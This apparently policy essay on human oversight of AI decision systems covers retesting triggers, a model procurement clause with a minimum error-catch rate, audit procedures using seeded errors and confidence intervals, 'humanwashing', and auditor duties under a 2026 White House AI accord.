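### Does AI change too fast for a standard?

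DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) records that ISO/IEC 42105 took more than two years to go from project start to public draft. HFES's standard for computer workstations dates from 2007, and the draft of its replacement appeared only in 2026. If a committee had started measuring in 2023 how fast programmers can approve an AI system's commands, it might have a limit ready by now, but Anthropic has since replaced most of those approvals with an automatic check. This delay is the strongest objection to binding limits, because an outdated limit can force companies to keep the way of working it was written for.

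The usual reply is that human limits change slowly, and only interfaces and AI error rates change fast. A standard could then fix the human side and require a new test whenever the system changes. The two meta-analyses give this some support, because the broad pattern stayed the same even as research moved from mostly older kinds of AI to generative AI. Findings about design were less stable. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one, so a 2024 standard that dismissed them as useless would already look doubtful.

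But a reviewer's miss rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong, where its errors occur and how the screen presents them, so the reply is wrong to treat it as a fixed trait of the person. The rate can change over time, since reviewers who rely on AI may lose skill. A limit of forty cases an hour therefore applies to one group of people using one version of a system, and a committee should not expect it to stay valid.

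The standard can still set the highest acceptable miss rate, the test method and who must take part in the test. The test would determine the permitted number of cases, which would change with the system. The NIOSH lifting equation works similarly. Its maximum load under ideal conditions stays at 23 kg, while an employer recalculates the limit for each job.

Retesting matters even when an update makes the AI more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports experiments in which an update that improved the AI could still make the team of person and AI perform worse. The experiments used an abstract game new to every player, so earlier experience could not affect the results.

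A hypothetical benefits office shows how a more accurate system can lead to more wrong decisions. The old system gets 10 claims in 100 wrong, all of them handwritten. The reviewer has learned to check handwritten claims closely and catches 9 of the errors. The new system gets only 5 in 100 wrong, but they are all typed claims, which the reviewer has come to trust, so she catches only 1. The system's accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 percent, but the number of wrong decisions that reach claimants has risen from 1 to 4 per 100 claims.

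Nothing on the reviewer's screen changed in this example, so a rule that required retesting only after visible changes would have missed the problem. The triggers below cover both visible and invisible changes. The figures are illustrative.

| Trigger | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see or do something new | An update adds a confidence score | The new screen, at the permitted pace |
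| Errors appear in new places | The AI now gets more than 1 percent of the cases it used to get right wrong | Seeded errors of the new kind |
| The error rate halves or doubles | Errors fall from 1 case in 50 to 1 in 100 | Detection at the new rate |
| Work moves outside the tested conditions | The employer adds night shifts or trainees | The same test under those conditions |
| Reviewers catch fewer errors | The monthly catch rate falls below the pass mark | A slower pace, until reviewers pass again |
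| A year passes without a test | Reviewers may have grown used to the system | The same test with experienced reviewers |

The provider can check for errors in new places without recruiting anybody by running both versions on the same stored cases. It should compare the new version with the last one that people tested, not with the previous update, because 20 small updates could each stay below the threshold but together produce a very different system. A provider can also reduce the need for retesting by training updates to fit better with what users have learned. The 2019 paper describes a way to do this while keeping accuracy high.

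HFES recommends that developers give users new training every time the AI software is updated. For a product that changes weekly, this would take a lot of working time, and training does not show whether people can catch the new errors. Routinely seeding errors into the work would take less time. An employer with 30 reviewers who each receive two seeded errors a day collects 300 results in a five-day week. Comparing the week before an update with the week after would reveal a large drop in detection, and lasting differences between reviewers would mostly cancel out because the same people work in both weeks. The comparison would be unreliable if the employer also changed shifts or hired new staff that week.

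### Who would pay for the data and keep it

At an assumed wage of €40 an hour, the 717 reviewer hours in the sample study would cost about €29,000, excluding researchers' pay and case preparation. A large AI provider could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a small one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* also warns that uncertainty about compliance may be especially hard on small businesses. If every company ran its own test, the public would also suffer from the same mistakes repeatedly, since companies have little reason to publish a poor result or help a competitor.

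Companies could share the cost, as the plant operators and vendors did when they paid Louisiana State University to test alarm limits. For a binding rule, it would be better to charge a fee to every provider that sells a covered system and have an independent body choose the researchers. The largest contributor then could not decide which limits the researchers test, and no single provider could withhold an unwelcome result.

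An organisation that does not sell AI needs to hold the seeded cases, because a provider that knew them in advance could design its product around them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, already does something similar for AI models. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes voluntary tests on data that the developers cannot see. The first three tasks cover image analysis, and none tests a person working with a model. To extend the programme to people, NIST would have to recruit reviewers as well as store data, and it may lack the resources. At the 2024 workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that organisations like NIST need more funding for the AI work they already have.

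NIST is also developing general methods for testing AI, but they may work against a common limit. Its draft framework, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) summarises, helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one test for everybody. Customised tests can reflect real work much better, but for a binding limit, at least part of the test has to be the same for every supplier so that the results can be compared.

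Unlike data on models, data on people could also be used against the people they describe. A record of how many errors each reviewer missed could help researchers find a safe workload, but an employer could also use it to decide whom to dismiss. The shared collection should therefore leave out names, and its rules should bar employers from using it in decisions about individual workers.

Fines based on the reported rates would discourage testing, as they would with GSA's accessibility reports. In Banks's similar example, rewards for staying accident-free can teach people not to report accidents. A regulator could avoid this by penalising companies that skip the test or hide its results, and by using separate inspections to decide whether a workplace meets the limit.

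AutoAnalysis is a partial model for keeping the evidence current, since it posts its data publicly and adds studies as they appear. But it accepts only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it would exclude companies' internal tests. The body that collects the fee could require companies to register each test before it starts and report the result, whatever it is.

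## Writing the requirement into a purchase contract and auditing it

A purchasing office that wants people to catch an AI system's errors can put a minimum catch rate in its next contract, without waiting for a standards committee or a legislature. The supplier accepts the obligation by signing.

The federal purchasing agency GSA shows how quickly a buyer can act. It consulted twice on a rule for AI purchases, then issued its contract clause in autumn 2026 as a "class deviation", which let it depart from its own purchasing regulations before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause had an effective date of 19 October, but contracting officers could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts. OSHA, by contrast, spent eight years on its ergonomics rule, and Congress voted to cancel it within four months.

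Under GSA's clause, the government may run automated tests on a model and suspend its use at any time. None of the terms that Will describes concerns the people who check the model's output.

A buyer can move this fast because it is spending its own money and needs only one supplier's consent. For the same reason, its clause protects nobody outside that purchase and contains only the safeguards the buyer wants. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* describes how the Pentagon, as a buyer, wanted fewer safeguards and pressed Anthropic to allow unconstrained use of its AI. When the company resisted, it lost its government contracts and was then labeled a "supply chain risk".

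Contracts may remain the main way to bind AI suppliers at the federal level for now. When the White House announced its AI accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### What US purchasing rules already require

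The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers how they buy it.

The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety or access to benefits. OMB presumes that AI used to decide claims for critical federal benefits is high-impact. An agency cannot avoid that classification just by having a person review the output.

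| Subject | What OMB requires for high-impact AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before deployment that reflect expected real-world outcomes, then continued monitoring | Whether the people using the system catch its errors |
| Training | "Sufficient and periodic" training, assessment and oversight of operators | What an operator must be able to do |
| Oversight | Human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Time per case, cases per shift, errors caught |
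| Users' views | A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate | Whether anyone tests the system with users, since usability testing is only a suggestion |

The agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these minimum practices, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, and limited pilot programmes are exempt.

Agencies can also decide that a use falls outside the category. The government's personnel office took that view of AI that helps evaluate job applicants, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That reading is questionable for some systems. If AI ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the AI has in effect rejected the other 480.

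Nearly all the testing that OMB requires is of the AI system. Its closest requirement to measuring people is an "assessment" of operators, which it does not define. An agency could define it as a test that includes deliberately planted errors. Under M-25-22, the data an agency uses for an independent evaluation should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to real cases, and the same rule would be useful for this test.

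Both memoranda exclude AI that is part of a national security system. For weapons, OMB refers to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. A 2022 Pentagon instruction requires programme managers to plan for human systems integration, which covers staffing, training and human factors engineering. Neither the directive nor the instruction limits how many decisions one operator may handle.

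A defense buyer has a better starting point in MIL-STD-46855A, because a contract that cites it already obliges the supplier to analyse workload and test with representative users. The buyer would mainly need to add a pass mark. The Pentagon has recently focused on other matters, however. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports on an October memo that supports presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". HFES wants Congress to prohibit AI in defense and other critical applications unless, among other conditions, tests show that it helps people detect and respond to its errors.

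### A model clause

Suppose a benefits office receives 40,000 claims a week. It buys an AI system that recommends approving or refusing each claim, and 80 of its officers make the decisions. The contract could include the following clause, whose figures are illustrative.

1. *Intended users.* The system is for the buyer's claims officers, including those in their first three months.
2. *Workload ceiling.* The software shall give no officer more than 20 claims in any hour or 100 in any day. Claims above the ceiling shall wait.
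3. *Minimum catch rate.* Working at the ceiling, officers shall correct at least 90 percent of wrong recommendations and wrongly change no more than 3 percent of correct ones.
4. *Test method.* Before acceptance, a tester chosen by the buyer shall seed 400 errors among 8,000 claims, with 80 officers who each review 100. The supplier shall not see the seeded claims beforehand. The system passes on catch rate if officers correct at least 374 errors.
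5. *Evidence.* The supplier shall deliver its analysis of how officers might miss errors, the results of its own tests with users, and its reason for each figure it proposed. The software shall log when an officer opens a claim, what the AI recommends and what the officer decides.
6. *Retest.* The supplier shall give 30 days' notice of any change to the model or the screen, and the buyer may require a new test before the change takes effect.
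7. *Remedy.* If the system fails a test, the supplier shall restore the last version that passed within two working days, and the buyer may withhold 20 percent of the monthly fee until the system passes. After 90 days the buyer may end the contract. The supplier owes nothing if the buyer raised the ceiling.

The test includes new officers because they will decide real claims. In the study of AI-written code, beginners fixed far fewer defects than advanced programmers, so including new officers will probably make the catch rate harder to reach. A supplier will charge more for that risk or spend more on making errors visible.

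The workload ceiling has to bind the buyer too. A supplier cannot sensibly promise a catch rate if the buyer can double the number of claims per officer the next week. The office needs all 80 officers if each reviews 500 claims per week, but would need only 40 at twice that pace. If it cannot hire enough people, claims will queue, and a claimant with no income may suffer more from a month's delay than from a small risk of error. The buyer could reduce the queue by letting the system approve low-value claims without review, as long as it checks a sample of them.

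A 90 percent catch rate is ambitious, since people checking coding agents in the earlier studies fell far short of it. A supplier might do better by showing the relevant document beside each recommendation, or by hiding the recommendation until the officer has reached a view. If no bidder will accept 90 percent, the buyer learns before signing that it cannot count on its officers to catch enough of a weak system's errors. The buyer could lower the figure to 60 percent, but would then need a more accurate AI system to protect claimants equally well.

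The acceptance test takes 400 hours of officers' time, or one full day of reviewing for the whole office. At an assumed $50 an hour, that costs $20,000, not counting the work of preparing 400 convincing errors. Two experienced officers should agree on the right answer to each seeded claim before the test, because a supplier that stands to lose a fifth of its fee will dispute any doubtful answers.

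The evidence term requires little extra effort from a supplier that has done the work. The buyer should restrict who can see officers' names in the logs.

Thirty days' notice is much stricter than GSA's clause, which requires a contractor to report a material change for the worse within seven calendar days, enough time for this office to decide 40,000 claims. The notice period would slow improvements, and the contract would need an exception for urgent security fixes. OMB already encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before deployment, or that vendors roll back versions that fail, so a federal buyer would have support for both terms.

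Withholding part of the fee is a more credible threat than ending the contract because the buyer keeps a system it depends on. GSA's terms also limit what termination costs the supplier. According to Will, a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause cannot exceed 25 percent of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. A harsher remedy could deter small suppliers from bidding.

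### The auditor's procedure

An acceptance test shows what officers can do under test conditions. In the test, one claim in 20 contained an error, which is probably a far higher rate than officers would see in a normal week, so the buyer also needs audits of ordinary work.

1. *Read the staffing plan.* If the plan provides 50 officers for 40,000 claims a week, each would have to decide 160 a day. The office cannot meet the ceiling of 100, and the auditor knows this before opening a log.
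2. *Sample the logs.* The auditor draws several hundred decisions at random, from different officers and times of day, and records how long each took and whether the officer overrode the AI. Experienced officers then decide a sample of closed claims again without seeing the recommendations. If this shows that the AI is wrong on 5 percent of claims, but officers override it on only 0.5 percent, they are catching at most a tenth of its errors.
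3. *Insert seeded errors.* The auditor adds 60 claims with wrong recommendations to one week's work, each for a different officer. These can be old claims with new names. Someone must remove each one before the office sends a letter or a payment. Officers should know that audits happen, but not when.
4. *Interview reviewers.* The auditor talks to officers without their managers and asks what happened the last time they disagreed with the AI. Perhaps an override requires a written explanation and a supervisor's approval, while agreement takes one click.
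5. *Report.* The report gives the number of errors seeded and caught, the uncertainty in the result, and the kinds of claim that the audit did not cover.

The 60 seeded claims add only about three hours to officers' workload, because everything else they review that week is real work. Most of the effort goes into writing errors that look natural. If an auditor reuses old errors, officers will soon recognize them, and the audit will test their memory instead of their ability to catch mistakes.

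Each step can miss something that another would find. Manheim and Homewood point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened. A log can show that a file was open for three minutes, but not whether anyone read it. Interviews can explain why a catch rate is poor, but they cannot measure the rate.

The auditor must also be free to report a bad result. Desai, who heads an audit firm, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a general endorsement, and that a firm that helped design the controls may not judge them objectively. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but both warnings are sound. The buyer should choose and pay the auditor, even if it recovers the fee from the supplier.

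### Why 54 out of 60 is not enough

Suppose officers catch 54 of the 60 seeded errors, exactly 90 percent. The supplier will claim to have met the standard, but the 60 errors are only a sample, and the officers might have caught 50 or 57 of a different 60.

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. The Wilson formula is a good choice for percentages near 100:

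Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of errors, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 60, this is (0.932 ± 0.082) ÷ 1.064, or about 80 to 95 percent. The officers' true rate could be well below or well above the standard. The contract should name the formula, because the simplest textbook method would give 82 to 98 percent for the same data.

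| Errors caught out of 60 | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 91% to over 99% | The rate is above 90% |
| 54 | 80% to 95% | Unclear |
| 49 | 70% to 89% | The rate is below 90% |

A result from 50 to 58 errors caught out of 60 is inconclusive, so the contract has to say whether the supplier must prove success or the buyer must prove failure. If the supplier must prove success, officers whose true catch rate is 95 percent will reach the required 59 only about one time in five. If the buyer must prove failure, officers whose true rate is only 80 percent will still catch at least 50, and so avoid failing, about a third of the time.

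The acceptance test uses 400 errors because a larger sample makes it fairer to put the burden on the supplier. Officers must catch at least 374 of them, or 93.5 percent, to pass. If all the judgments were independent, catching 372 would be enough to put the lower end of the interval above 90 percent. The pass mark is two higher because each officer judges five errors, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgments. Officers who truly catch 95 percent would then pass about nine times in ten.

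In an audit, the office could treat a score of 49 or lower as a breach and 59 or higher as a pass. If the score fell from 50 to 58, the auditor would keep seeding claims until the total reached 400. The contract should fix that total in advance, because an auditor who checks the score every week and stops when it looks decisive is more likely to reach a wrong verdict.

### When the reviewer is there for show

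A company can appoint a reviewer, train them and log every click without getting any useful review. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing. They use "humanwashing" for language, such as "human in the loop", that puts an AI system in the best possible light while obscuring what the person does. Manheim and Homewood similarly describe people being "included to check a box" in systems that weren't built to respect their judgment.

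The law can encourage companies to add reviewers who do little. Wilson and colleagues note that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". A company that adds a reviewer may escape those duties, however little the reviewer does. They suggest asking what effect the reviewer has and whether any work demonstrates it. An auditor can answer these questions without proving that the company meant to mislead anyone. This helps because many managers probably believe their reviewers are effective.

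In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system that flagged claims for refusal. At that rate, 300,000 requests take about 100 hours, while three minutes each would take 15,000 hours. Cigna disputed the report and described the software as simple sorting technology, not AI. The problem for the patient is much the same either way, because the decision carried the name of a doctor who had no time to consider it.

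An auditor who sampled the logs would have seen a 1.2-second average immediately. Other signs are more ambiguous, so an auditor should look for innocent explanations before drawing conclusions.

| What the auditor finds | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Officers agree with the AI on 99.5% of claims | The AI is nearly always right | Have experienced officers decide closed claims again without seeing the recommendation |
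| A typical review takes 8 seconds | Officers read the file in another program first | Compare that program's logs |
| Fifty approvals arrive in the last ten minutes of a shift | Officers enter the day's decisions together | Watch a shift and ask |
| Nobody has ever stopped the system | It has never had a serious fault | Stage a fault and see who acts |

An employer that expects an audit could improve the first two figures without improving review, by keeping each file open for three minutes and telling officers to override a few recommendations a day. Detection of seeded errors is much harder to fake, because officers who have not read the file will not know which recommendations to override.

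### What the White House accord asks of auditors

Six of the largest AI companies are about to hire outside auditors, but not to check human engineering requirements in purchase contracts. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

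The external auditor has to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The controls cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways. Human factors is not named, although "like" leaves room for other areas.

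An auditor could reasonably examine human limits where they affect a company's own controls. If an employee must read thousands of alerts about a model's behaviour, detection operates as intended only if that person notices the serious one. The auditor could plant fake alerts to test this. But the accord's wording gives an auditor little reason to test whether a customer's benefits officers catch wrong recommendations, or how a chatbot affects someone who has been talking to it for five hours.

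The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor who starts on the first deadline may have to wait a month for a standard to audit against. No date has been set for auditors to finish their work.

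Desai points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A federal agency that buys from one of the six could act sooner by making the auditor's report a contract deliverable and requiring the audit to include seeded alerts.
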